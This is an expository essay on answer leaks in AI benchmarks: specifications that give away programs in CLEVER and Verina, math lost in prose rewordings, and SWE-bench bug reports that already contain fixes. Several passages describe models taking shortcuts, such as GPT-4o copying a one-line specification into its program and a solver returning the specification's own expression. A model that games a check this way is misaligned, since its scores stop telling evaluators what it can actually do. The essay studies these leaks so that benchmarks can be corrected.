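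The leak is more direct when the solver works from a formal specification. *DafnyBench* (2024), a collection of programs in the verification language Dafny, shows two examples from an earlier benchmark where the specification closely resembles the program. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed *CLEVER* to prevent this, adapting 161 of the 164 HumanEval programming problems to Lean. For each problem, the solver first turns an English description into a formal specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden one written by a person. The solver then writes a program and proves that it satisfies the human-written specification.

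The Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it, show how that specification can give the program away. In simplified form, a careless version looks like this, where `f` stands for the solver's program:

```
def leakySpec (f : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  match n with
  | 0     => f 0 = 0
  | 1     => f 1 = 1
  | k + 2 => f (k + 2) = f k + f (k + 1)
```

The right-hand sides of the three equations are already the program:

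```
def fib : Nat → Nat
  | 0     => 0
  | 1     => 1
  | k + 2 => fib k + fib (k + 1)
```

Thakur and colleagues call the first version a computable specification, because it spells out a calculation that Lean can carry out. They use non-computable ones instead, which state what counts as a correct result without providing a way to calculate it. Here `IsFib n r` means that r is the nth Fibonacci number:

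```
inductive IsFib : Nat → Nat → Prop
  | zero : IsFib 0 0
  | one  : IsFib 1 1
  | step : ∀ n a b, IsFib n a → IsFib (n + 1) b →
             IsFib (n + 2) (a + b)

def hiddenSpec (f : Nat → Nat) (n : Nat) : Prop :=
  IsFib n (f n)
```

Lean can check a proof that 8 is the sixth Fibonacci number under these rules, but it can't run the rules to get 8. So a solver can't paste the specification into its program.

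A solver can still read the recursion from a specification written as a relation. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) calls this protection "incomplete" and uses the Fibonacci specification as its example. The recursive program is easy to recover from that relation because the `step` rule still adds the two previous numbers. To hide the recursion, the writer would have to define the numbers another way, for instance as the number of ways to cover a row of n − 1 squares with tiles one or two squares long. The solver would then have to discover the recursion and prove that it gives the same numbers.

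Some problems have no such alternative. Thakur and colleagues left out the MD5 checksum, a standard fingerprint for files, partly because its specification has to describe the exact computation. Other specifications barely hide the answer. For adding x and y, their specification requires that the result minus x minus y equals zero, but the English description already asks for the sum.

### When hiding the program breaks the specification

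Thakur and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their approach with a function that should return "true" exactly when a list of numbers reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. Given a specification that states this in one line, GPT-4o copied the line into its program and proved it correct in a few steps. The non-computable version instead lists four conditions:

- if the result is true, the list is a palindrome;
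- if the result is true, the sum is at most w;
- if the list is not a palindrome, the result is false;
- if the sum is more than w, the result is false.

GPT-4o wrote a sensible program for this version but failed to prove it correct, which Thakur and colleagues take as a sign that the task now requires reasoning. But the last two conditions only repeat the first two in reverse. As printed, none of the four requires the result ever to be true, so a program that always returns "false" satisfies them all. Thakur and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, FVAPPS, for including a problem that a program can pass by always returning zero, and their own example has the same weakness.

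In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit the whole CLEVER benchmark and found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 problems. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding, and is correcting the benchmark. In 48 of the 80, the cause was a slip in writing Lean, such as "P and Q" where the writer meant "if P then Q". Nobody has shown that specifications written to hide the program contain more such slips than plain ones. They do take a lot of work, though, with each taking about 25 minutes to write and another 15 to review, and some taking more than an hour.

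The faults also change what CLEVER's scores mean. In the original tests, no model completed more than one of the 161 problems within the ten-minute limit. Sosso and colleagues gave newer models better tools and more time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 59. When they let it prove its programs against its own specifications and accepted any defensible reading of the English, it succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore came from wrong specifications and the requirement to match one particular reading, not from hidden structure.

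Gloeckle and colleagues propose leaving the specification alone and restricting the program. In Verina, another Lean benchmark, one problem asks how many numbers in a list fall below a threshold. Its specification includes an expression that counts them, and a solver returned that expression as its answer. Gloeckle and colleagues instead require the solver to write out the calculation with loops and changing variables, and they use a language model to reject programs that only wrap a ready-made expression. Under this rule, GPT-5's success rate on Verina fell from 75.1% to 51.9%. The drop doesn't measure the leak alone, because a loop is harder to verify than a single expression, and solvers sometimes took the same shortcut when the specification contained no program. Unlike rewording, though, the rule can't make the specification unfaithful, because it leaves the specification unchanged.

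### One sentence for each constraint

Removing formulas and jargon may hide less of the structure than it seems to. A solver can turn the bakery story into formulas one sentence at a time without knowing that it is a linear program. The audit of *FrontierOR* requires every element of the formulation to have a counterpart in the prose. A faithful question can't avoid this correspondence entirely, because it has to give the solver every constraint.

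*NLData2Opt* makes the related criticism that older optimization benchmarks supply every number in ready-to-use form, so the model only has to find each one and put it in the right place. Its own tasks move the numbers into separate tables, add irrelevant columns, and sometimes require the solver to calculate a value. The bakery question could do the same by giving a price of $8 and ingredient costs of $5 instead of a profit of $3. Scores generally fell once the numbers were in tables, even when no such calculation was needed. These changes make a question harder without making it less faithful, but the added work is mostly handling data, which is a different skill from recognising a type of problem.

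Transcription is not trivial for models, however. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, varied the wording and the mathematics of optimization problems separately. When they made the language more complex and kept the mathematics fixed, accuracy stayed stable. When they added a few simple constraints in plain sentences, it dropped clearly. In the knapsack problem, for example, they required exactly one of the first two items, and reduced the capacity by 2 kg if the third was included. In symbols this is only

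x₁ + x₂ = 1 and Σ wᵢxᵢ ≤ C − 2x₃.

Accuracy fell even when an exact solving program did the calculation, and in some failures the model had left out constraints. Chen and colleagues suspect that models rely on the standard forms of familiar problems. If so, naming the problem type could sometimes mislead a model into writing the standard formula and overlooking the unusual condition.

Errors in stating constraints are also among the most common faults in the FrontierOR programs, accounting for 39% of those identified for Claude Opus 4.6. When the formulation was added to the prose, the average share of solutions that satisfied the constraints fell slightly, from 49% to 46%, which suggests that misreading the prose was not the main cause of these errors. At least some arise later, when the model adds mathematics of its own. In one routing task, Opus tried to rule out disconnected loops by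 numbering the stops, but its conditions required each of two neighbouring stops to come before the other.

The case for hiding structure is therefore strongest for structure that the problem doesn't have to state. The bakery question must give the bakery's limits, but it need not say that the best plan lies where two of them meet. A bin-packing question must give the sizes of the items and the bins, but it can leave the solver to find the packing patterns.

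## The view that the mathematics should be stated openly

Hiding a problem's structure makes sense only if the solver is supposed to find it. A builder who wants to know whether a model can optimize or write proofs has less reason to wrap the mathematics in a story. On this view, the question should state the formula, and sometimes the answer, and the builder should say what the score then measures. One argument for this is that working from a known formula or answer is a separate ability. The other is that prose written to hide mathematics often leaves some of it out, so solvers lose marks on questions that no longer have the intended answer.

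### A supplied answer defines a different task

Suppose the bakery question reads, "Prove that no plan earns more than $10." The solver doesn't have to find the $10, but it still has to work out how to combine the two limits into a proof. Mathematicians often believe a statement but have no proof of it. An engineer may likewise already have a written model and need only its best value.

The definition of a leak allows for this, because what counts as a step of the solution depends on the task. "$10" is the last step if the task is to find the most the bakery can earn, but any problem that asks for a proof of that bound has to state "$10", so including it doesn't inflate scores. By this reasoning, Easy Mode theorem statements are sound tests of proof, and the mistake is to present scores on them as evidence that a model can find answers.

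Stating the mathematics also makes failures easier to interpret. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, rewrote contest problems as stories and asked models to write out only the underlying mathematics. GPT-5 did this correctly 81.4% of the time, and it solved 82.7% of the problems it had formulated correctly. A single score on the stories reflects both formulating and solving, while a question in notation tests only solving.

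The argument depends on people reporting the task along with the score, which they don't always do. Logical Intelligence, for example, left the task unclear when it reported its PutnamBench result. An accurate description also doesn't help if the task leaves the model no work to do. When GPT-4o copied a one-line specification into its program, "writes programs from specifications" would have been a true description of the test, but the result showed very little.

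### Brackets in prose

Prose can lose mathematics because it has no brackets. Take the expression (A + B) × C. A faithful wording is:

> The bakery supplies C shops. Each shop gets A loaves and B rolls. How many items does the bakery supply?

A shorter wording is ambiguous:

> The bakery makes A loaves and B rolls for each of its C shops. How many items does it make?

"For each of its C shops" may apply to both the loaves and the rolls, or only to the rolls, which would give A + B × C. With two loaves, three rolls and four shops, the answer is 20 on the first reading and 14 on the second. A solver that answers 14 has read the sentence reasonably, but the answer key lists 20.

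Notation avoids this. Here is the same expression in prefix notation, which puts each operation before the things it applies to, and in JSON, a common data format:

```
(* (+ A B) C)

{"op": "*",
 "left": {"op": "+", "left": "A", "right": "B"},
 "right": "C"}
```

### The round-trip study

In *The Communication Bottleneck*, Suau, Ferrando and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured how much mathematics is preserved when it is translated into prose and back. They generated 2,450 arithmetic expressions with two to eight operations, nested two to six levels deep. One model, the writer, turned each expression into a word problem of two or three sentences, keeping letters for the unknown numbers. A second model, the reader, saw only the word problem and tried to recover the expression. The algebra program SymPy then checked whether the two expressions were equivalent, so C × (A + B) was accepted for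 (A + B) × C. Sixteen models took both roles, which made 256 pairings. Twelve of the models were open-weight, with up to 32 billion parameters, and the other four, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were commercial.

A writer could cheat by putting the formula in the story, so a simple filter checks each text for mathematical notation. It rejects a text if +, * or / is next to a capital letter or digit, or if an opening bracket comes directly before a capital letter or a closing bracket directly after one. For example, it rejects texts containing "A + B" or "(A * C)".

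Suau and colleagues acknowledge that the guard ignores the minus sign, which looks the same as a hyphen, and brackets next to digits, so "A - B" and "(5 - 3)" both pass. The printed patterns also miss the signs × and ÷. The guard checks only symbols, so a formula written entirely in words, such as "add A to B and multiply the result by C", passes too.

A missed leak raises measured accuracy because the reader can copy the formula instead of interpreting the story, and that success then counts as evidence that the prose conveyed the structure. Rejected texts already count as failures for every reader, so a stricter guard against leaks could only turn successes into failures. The reported accuracies are therefore more likely to understate than overstate how much structure is lost in prose.

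The best pair, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, recovered 92.9% of the expressions. Pairs among the four commercial models averaged 74.7%, and pairs among the twelve open-weight models averaged 9.4%.

Suau and colleagues also gave the Qwen3 family of open models the expressions in prefix notation and JSON, to separate information lost in the prose from the models' errors in reading it. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions recovered 85% to 88% of the expressions from the better of the two notations, 18 to 20 percentage points more than from the best prose. The gap grew as the expressions became more complex. But a notation helps only if it is familiar to the model. Qwen3-8B recovered 75.9% from JSON and 37.5% from prefix notation. The study gives no such comparison for the commercial models, whose best result from prose is higher than Qwen3's from notation.

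### Who loses the meaning

Suau and colleagues attribute a failed round trip to the reading model if at least one of the sixteen models recovered the expression from the same text, and to the writing model if none did. By this rule, at least 73.6% of failures arise in the writing step.

"At least" is partly justified, because the rule counts an ambiguous text as faithful, and treats the other readers as mistaken, if one reader happens to choose the intended meaning. Smaller panels of readers also gave higher figures, up to 91.1%. But the figure isn't a true minimum, because adding better readers could only lower it.

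One of the published examples also casts doubt on the rule. For F + 8 + E, Qwen3-32B wrote about F flower bulbs planted in spring, 8 more flowers by summer and E more added later. The readers all replaced F with D, a letter that appears nowhere in the text. Suau and colleagues blame the wording, but the story is clear enough to a person, and a fault in the test's set-up could also explain why all the readers made the same odd mistake.

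The average also hides large differences between writers. A text that nobody can recover fails sixteen times, so the published counts of failures show roughly how many such texts each model wrote:

| Writer | Average accuracy across readers | Share of failures blamed on the writer | Texts that no reader recovered (of 2,450) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.2% | 3.1% | about 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.4% | 9.8% | about 110 |
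| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.6% | 31.4% | about 460 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5% | 40.4% | about 500 |
| Phi-4 | 25.8% | 70.5% | about 1,090 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.8% | 73.4% | about 1,350 |

A builder who uses a writer as good as GPT-5 would therefore lose the meaning of fewer than 2% of these expressions. The test was also harsh, because the writers had to fit eight operations into two or three sentences and random expressions often make no sense as stories. The writers could not revise their work, and the study turned off the models' step-by-step thinking. The results are therefore better evidence that careless prose loses mathematical meaning than that prose has to lose it.

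### Faithful prose can be close to the formula

GPT-5's faithfulness can expose a formula's structure, though. For C − F × (F − (7 + F + D)), it wrote a basketball story that ends, "Multiply that result by F, then take that amount away from C." The story contains no notation, but it is close to the formula written out in words. A builder who wants to hide the structure would call this a structural leak.

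Suau and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which round trips between the open-weight models would succeed, then measured how much each feature contributed to its predictions. The share of arithmetic words in the text, such as "sum", "divided" and "remaining", contributed 19.5% of the total, second only to the size of the model that wrote the text. A higher share predicted more success. The words that a builder would remove to hide a problem's structure are therefore associated with texts that readers can decode.

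This evidence is suggestive at best. The classifier was right 88.1% of the time, only slightly more than the 87.8% it would have scored by always predicting failure. The list of 109 arithmetic words also includes "how", "many" and "each", which appear in ordinary questions, so part of the effect may come from whether the text asks a clear question.

The training experiments also support this view. Training on about 3,600 examples with the same operations and tree shapes as the test raised all ten open-weight writers that received it above untrained Gemini 3.1 Pro. Training on invented assembly instructions without arithmetic improved every writer, but by less. Before the assembly training, Phi-4 turned G × (D + C) / H into a story about a musician counting beats, which was better disguised but didn't describe the same calculation. Afterward, it wrote numbered steps, starting with an instruction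 to add D and C.

### When the answer key no longer fits

A lost bracket does more damage in a benchmark than in the round-trip study because it may go unnoticed. For *MathCAMPS*, Mishra, Poesia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 turn symbolic problems into school word problems and checked 245 by hand. In 30 of them (12.2%), the symbolic problem's answer was wrong for the word problem.

Rewriting existing questions carries a similar risk. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three earlier rewriting methods and found that the reference answer was correct for 87% to 95% of rewritten primary-school problems from GSM8K and 80% to 87% of rewritten problems from the harder MATH dataset. Not all of these errors come from wording, since some methods also change the numbers and so need a new answer.

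A few flawed questions can change how models rank. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) looked for reworded questions that most models got wrong after answering the original correctly. They found errors this way in 4 of the 129 groups of questions in MathCheck, a published test of mathematical reasoning. Removing those groups moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

Expert review can also miss errors. Cao and colleagues had three experts check each story, partly by independently working out the abstract problem from it. One of their printed examples is based on a contest problem that counts ordered triples of positive integers, each at most 729, whose cubes add up to a multiple of 2,187. There are 885,735 such triples, and the answer is the last three digits, 735. In the story, three drones take numbers of steps that "must remain below a certain threshold", and the clues set the threshold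 at 729, so each drone can take at most 728 steps. This excludes 12,313 triples and changes the answer to 422, so a solver that reads the story exactly would be marked wrong.

### What notation leaves untested

Despite these faults, the main objection to printing the formula still holds, which is that many users don't have one. A bakery owner knows the oven's capacity and the price of a cake, and needs help turning them into a mathematical problem. A high score on linear programs already written in notation is weak evidence that a model can give that help.

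The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that this would be a serious omission. Putting the problems into stories, without deliberately making the reasoning harder, lowered accuracy by an average of 13 points for both open and proprietary models. When the stories also replaced some stated conditions with small puzzles, as in the drone example, accuracy fell by 34 points for open models and 20 for proprietary ones. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, GPT-5 fell from 90% to 80% with the stories alone and to 66.7% with the puzzles added. Each version had only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

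For three models, the researchers examined stories that the model got wrong although it had solved the original problem. GPT-5, as judge, classified about 80% of these failures as wrong formulations. But a badly worded story can also cause a wrong formulation. In their example of a misreading, DeepSeek-R1 had to infer that a gear needs at least ten seconds per rotation. The text says that the time for one rotation is adjustable, "but it must not exceed six rotations per minute", which literally compares a length of time with a speed. Bad wording therefore probably caused some of the errors attributed to the models' reading, although three experts accepted the stories and GPT-5 solved most of them.

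A builder can test both abilities by asking the same problem in prose and in notation. The difference between the scores estimates how much accuracy is lost in reading the situation, provided the prose is faithful to the formal problem.

### The round trip as a check

Translating each story back into symbols can test that condition, whichever view the builder holds. Mishra and colleagues had GPT-4 do this without seeing the original and discarded the story if the answer changed. This removed 25 of the 30 unfaithful problems and 7 faithful ones, and 97.7% of the remaining problems were faithful. *OptMATH* reports 99.6% accuracy in a hand-checked sample of the optimization problems that passed its version of the test.

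It matters that the second model translates the story back instead of solving it. *Neuro-Symbolic Data Generation for Math Reasoning* (2024) describes the simpler method of comparing GPT-4's answer to the story with the exact answer. Used as a filter, that method would also discard faithful problems that GPT-4 can't solve, which are the ones a hard test needs.

The translator must also not see the original, for much the same reason that a solver must not see the answer. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) studied the reverse problem of checking whether a formal specification matches an English requirement. One model describes the specification in English, and another compares that description with the requirement. When the first model could see the requirement, accuracy fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points because its description tended to echo the requirement. The blind method was 4.2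 to 6.0 points more accurate than a single model that saw both texts and had the same guidance. In a variant where the judge also saw the specification, this advantage almost disappeared with the strongest judge, so the extra step may matter less as models improve.

Comparing answers still misses changes that don't affect the answer. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a stricter method that translates a text into formal language, back into prose and into formal language again, and then tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. This works where such a test exists, as in arithmetic, but *OptMATH* describes the exact equivalence of two optimization models as an open research question.

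Builders who hide structure can use the same check. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) forbids recursive definitions in its program specifications so that they don't give away the implementation. One model then rewrites the problem description to match the specification, and another compares the result with the original description to catch anything the specification leaves out.

The check can also make a test easier. If a builder keeps only the stories that one model translates correctly, the test loses the faithful stories that the model misreads, and so loses some of its reading difficulty. The rule that Suau and colleagues use to assign blame suggests keeping a story if any one of several different readers recovers the original, even if the others get it wrong.

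## Whether removing a leak changes the scores

A leak distorts a test only if it changes how many questions the solver gets right. The direct way to measure this is to give the solver the same problems with and without the leak. The best-known estimate, from software engineering, instead throws out the solver's successes on leaking questions, which gives a much larger effect.

### How much a leak can add

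Suppose a share p of the questions in a test leak. A solver gets a fraction s of the neutrally worded questions right and a fraction L of the leaking ones, so its reported score is (1 − p)s + pL. If the leaking questions would be as hard as the others once reworded, its score without leaks would be s, and

inflation = (1 − p)s + pL − s = p(L − s).

If 30% of questions leak (p = 0.3), and a model scores 0.4 on questions without a leak (s) and 0.9 on questions with one (L), the reported score is 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55 instead of 0.40. If every question leaks, p is 1 and the score is inflated by L − s. The comparison of 215 miniF2F theorems solved with the leak and 57 without it is an example of this second case, but the format also changed, so the leak may not explain the whole difference.

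Since L can't exceed 1, the inflation can't exceed p(1 − s). If 30% of questions leak, a solver that would score 40% without leaks can gain up to 18 points, but one that would score 80% can gain at most 6. Leaks therefore tend to shrink the differences between solvers' scores. If both solvers answer 90% of the leaking questions correctly, they score 55% and 83%, a gap of 28 points instead of 40.

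The formula assumes that the leaking questions are otherwise typical, and they may not be. Someone who reports a software bug is probably more likely to suggest a fix when the fix is short, and short fixes are easier to find even without a hint. Let s′ be the fraction of the leaking questions that the solver would get right in neutral wording. The true inflation is then p(L − s′), and a tester has to reword those questions to measure s′.

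Suppose a test has 100 questions, 30 of which leak their answers. A solver gets 28 of the 70 clean questions and 27 of the 30 leaking ones right, for a score of 55%. The leaking questions are also easy, so the solver would still get 21 of them right if they were worded neutrally.

| What the tester does with the 30 leaking questions | Corrected score | Apparent inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Rewords them | 49 of 100 (49%) | 6 points |
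| Deletes them | 28 of 70 (40%) | 15 points |
| Keeps them but counts every success as a failure | 28 of 100 (28%) | 27 points |

Only rewording the leaking questions gives the right figure for the leak's effect. Deleting them replaces s′ with s, which counts the easiness of those questions as an effect of the leak. Counting successes on them as failures sets s′ to zero, which assumes the solver could not have answered any of them without the leak. The result, pL, is therefore an upper bound on the effect.

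Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, which complicates measuring the effect of rewording. Suppose a tester asks n questions in their original and reworded forms, and b successes become failures while c failures become successes. The estimated inflation is (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n. With 500 questions, 40 losses and 20 gains, the estimate is 4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.5. A tester who rewords only the questions that the solver got right cannot observe gains, and so will usually find some inflation even when there is none.

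### Bug reports that include the fix

SWE-bench is a set of 2,294 programming tasks taken from GitHub, a website where developers share code. Each task starts from an issue, which is a bug report or feature request, in one of 12 Python projects. The solver gets the code and the issue and must write a patch, a change to the code. Hidden tests check whether the patch works. The tests take the place of a formal specification, and the developers' own patch is the reference answer. The person who writes the issue is usually just someone who ran into the bug, but sometimes already knows the fix.

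Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, examined the successes of SWE-Agent, a program that lets a language model browse and edit code. Running on GPT-4, SWE-Agent had solved more of SWE-bench than any other open-source system at the time. The first author extended the work in a thesis, also titled *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, 2025), which prints several of the leaks. One, an answer leak, is a report about sympy, an algebra library, that contains the exact code of the fix. Another, closer to a structural leak, is a report about the web framework Django. It describes a security flaw in which password-reset tokens stay valid after a user changes email address, and then names the function that should take the address into account.

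The reported success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% in the original paper and to 4.58% in the thesis. The counts of patches show how:

| | Paper, October 2024 | Thesis, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Issues reported as solved | 286 (12.47%) | 286 (12.47%) |
| Removed because the logs did not confirm that all tests passed | 35 | 35 |
| Removed because the issue gave or hinted at the fix | 82 | 84 |
| Removed because weak tests had accepted a doubtful patch | 78 | 62 |
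| Successes left | 91 (3.97%) | 105 (4.58%) |

About a third of the 251 confirmed successes involved a leak. But leaks account for only 3.6 of the 8.5 points lost in the paper and 3.7 of the 7.9 lost in the thesis. Weak tests and missing confirmations account for the rest.

All the percentages are shares of the full 2,294 issues, which means the researchers kept the leaking issues in the test and counted successes on them as failures. This is the upper-bound method. Even the 3.6 points would be correct only if SWE-Agent could have fixed none of those 82 bugs without the suggestion.

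The figure for weak tests is uncertain for a different reason. Aleithan classifies one Django patch as incorrect because it reverses the keys of a dictionary rather than the whole dictionary. In Python, reversing a dictionary produces its keys in reverse order, so the two operations do the same thing.

Two smaller versions of the benchmark have the same problem. Leaks were involved in 21 of SWE-Agent's 54 successes on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 issues, and in 43 of its 112 successes on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500. Leaks therefore account for at most 7.0 of the 18.0 points it scored on Lite and 8.6 of the 22.4 it scored on Verified. Human annotators had screened Verified for clear issues and fair tests, but the clarity check would tend to keep issues with leaks, because stating the fix makes an issue clearer.

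### What happened when the fixes came out

Aleithan's thesis also includes a rewording test on AutoCodeRover, another coding agent, running on GPT-4o. The agent had solved 94 issues, and she found some kind of leak in 64 of them. She removed the leaked material by hand and ran the agent again.

| What the issue had contained | Issues | Still solved after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Hints only | 45 | 25 (56%) |
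| A direct solution | 16 | 11 (69%) |
| Both | 3 | 1 (33%) |

The thesis reports a total of 39 still solved, although the three groups add up to 37. If 39 is correct, AutoCodeRover lost 25 of the 64 successes. The upper-bound method would have thrown out all 64.

Some of those 25 losses probably have nothing to do with leaks. The test included only issues that AutoCodeRover had already solved, so the number solved could not rise, and the thesis reports no second run on the unchanged text. If the system solves a typical issue of this kind in 80% of attempts, it would lose about 13 of the 64 on a second run with nothing removed.

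The edits could bias the result in either direction. In one Django issue, the reporter blames a mishandled line break in a database query and offers two lines of code as a temporary fix. The edited version drops the two lines but still names the faulty function and quotes the line that contains the bug. A solver given that text doesn't have to find the bug, so the comparison misses part of the leak's effect. The thesis also counts descriptions of expected behaviour as hints and removes them. A bug report that doesn't say what the program should do may no longer determine the right fix, and lower scores on such issues then come from an incomplete question.

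Aleithan reads the 69% as a sign that direct solutions were the most useful kind of leak. If anything, it is evidence against this, because the system did best without the leaked help when that help had been a complete solution. That group had only 16 issues, so the difference from 56% could easily be chance.

If SWE-Agent had lost the same share of its leaked successes as AutoCodeRover did, it would have lost about 33 of 84. That would have cut its 12.47% by 1.4 points, more than a tenth of the score. This estimate is very rough, and it is probably too high because there was no control run.

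The thesis also tested four systems on 548 newer issues, posted after October 2023 and screened for leaks. AutoCodeRover scored 3.83%, compared with a published 18.83% on SWE-bench. This comparison can't isolate the effect of leaks, because using newer issues also removed contamination, and the issues came from a different mix of projects, with none from Django. The scores were also measured differently. People checked the patches for the new issues by hand and rejected about two-thirds of those that had passed the tests, while the 18.83% counts every patch that passed.

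### Two objections to calling it a leak

The first objection is that solvers never saw some of the leaks. Both versions of *SWE-Bench+* count a fix as leaked if it appears in the issue or in the comments below it, and both describe the comments as part of the solver's input. But *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes the input as the code plus the issue's title and body, without comments. If so, a fix that appears only in the comments could not have helped the solvers, and the count of 82 or 84 leaked successes is too high. The thesis doesn't give separate totals for issues and comments, so the size of the error is unclear.

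The objection doesn't refute the whole finding. The sympy fix and the suggestions in both Django examples are in the bodies of the issues. In the rewording test, Aleithan edited the issue descriptions, so at least some of the leaks were in text that AutoCodeRover had read.

Brand and Denain also raise a more basic objection, that a suggested fix is a normal part of a bug report. Many projects' bug report forms ask for one. Maintainers use these suggestions, so a coding assistant should too. Brand and Denain still accept that the suggestions are worth keeping in mind when interpreting scores.

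Whether a fix suggested in a bug report counts as a leak depends on what the test is meant to measure, as with theorem statements that include the answer. The suggestion belongs in a test of how well a model handles bug reports as they arrive, but it inflates scores in a test of whether a model can work out a repair for unfamiliar code. People have used SWE-bench scores for both purposes.

A suggestion in a real report can also be wrong. Brand and Denain describe a sympy issue whose suggested fix differs slightly from the one the developers adopted. They cite another issue, which suggests a kind of warning that the official patch doesn't use, as an example of an unclear description or an overly strict test. A solver that follows such a suggestion may fail as a result, which is one way for L to fall below s′.

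Annotators' estimates of difficulty also support the suspicion that leaking issues are easier than average. They judged that an experienced engineer could make 39% of the fixes in SWE-bench Verified in under 15 minutes, and the official patches for these change five lines on average. A bug report has room for a five-line fix, but rarely for one that takes several hours. If leaking issues are easier, deleting them would leave a harder test, which would account for part of the drop in scores.

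### SWE-bench in 2026

The main complaints about the benchmark are now faulty tests and contamination, rather than leaks in the issue text. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro. The best score on Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited the tasks that models often failed, 27.6% of the total, to see whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. OpenAI also cited contamination, since models had learned from the published issues and fixes in training.

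Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Eight months before OpenAI's audit, Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were invalid.

The cap on inflation may explain why leaks now matter less here. They can add little to the score of a model that would solve most of the issues in neutral wording, and faulty tests and memorised fixes can easily have a larger effect. On a harder test, where s is low, the same share of leaks could add far more.

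Newer collections also differ in who writes the issue. SWE-smith, for example, plants bugs in working code and has a language model write the bug report. The model has access to the change that caused the bug, just as the writer of a bakery story has access to the linear program. Anyone building a collection this way can easily run a proper rewording test by having the model write each report twice, with and without a suggested fix, and running the solver on both versions of every report.

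### A game with its equilibrium in the prompt

Game theory provides a cleaner experiment, because deleting one sentence can remove the leak and leave everything else in place. The best-known game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In a common version the payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
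|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but if both defect, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In symbols, if u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs, the pair (a*, b*) is an equilibrium when

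u₁(a*, b*) ≥ u₁(a, b*) for every a, and u₂(a*, b*) ≥ u₂(a*, b) for every b.

Mutual cooperation fails this condition because either player could switch and get 5. Some games have an equilibrium only if the players choose at random with the right probabilities. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ, each player has to show heads half the time.

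In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play games like these against copies of themselves for 50 rounds. The prompt showed the payoffs and the history of play, and told the model to maximise its own total. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, it also included the sentence "Nash: both defect, but mutual cooperation is Pareto optimal." (An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another.) That sentence would have leaked the complete answer if the question had been "What is the equilibrium?" The researchers acknowledged that a model might just follow the statement, so they deleted it and ran the game again.

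They then made further changes one at a time. First they dropped the game's name and presented it as a neutral task. Next they converted each payoff x to 2x + 1, which leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Finally, they replaced the labels Cooperate and Defect with Circle and Square. The table shows how often the first player chose Cooperate or the equivalent shape.

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
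|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named and equilibrium stated | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Equilibrium sentence deleted | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Game not named | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Labels changed to Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

Deleting the equilibrium sentence barely changed play. The largest shift, 9 points for Qwen2.5-72B, moved play towards the equilibrium and is within the variation between runs. The shift disappeared when the researchers turned off random sampling, so that the model always gave its most likely answer.

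Changing the labels had a much larger effect on the three bigger models, which no longer cooperated reliably once the word "cooperate" was gone. In six randomly generated games with neutral labels and the same conflict of interest as the Prisoner's Dilemma, these models cooperated between 0% and 39% of the time. The effect of the labels depends on sampling, since Qwen2.5-72B still chose the cooperative shape in every round when sampling was off.

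### Why deleting the sentence changed so little

These results don't show that stating the answer is harmless. Three of the models already cooperated in every round with the sentence in place, so removing it couldn't have raised their cooperation even if the sentence had been pushing them towards defection. Only Llama-3-8B's cooperation rate could have risen, and it went from 2% to 3%.

Removing one leak shows little if another remains. Without the sentence, the prompt still called the game the Prisoner's Dilemma. A model trained on text about the game could produce the equilibrium from the name alone, so the sentence may have been redundant even for Llama-3-8B. When the researchers removed the name too, cooperation rose from 3% to 51%, and with sampling off it reached 100%. To check whether the name had hidden the sentence's effect, they would have had to add the sentence to the unnamed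 game, which was not among the five combinations they ran.

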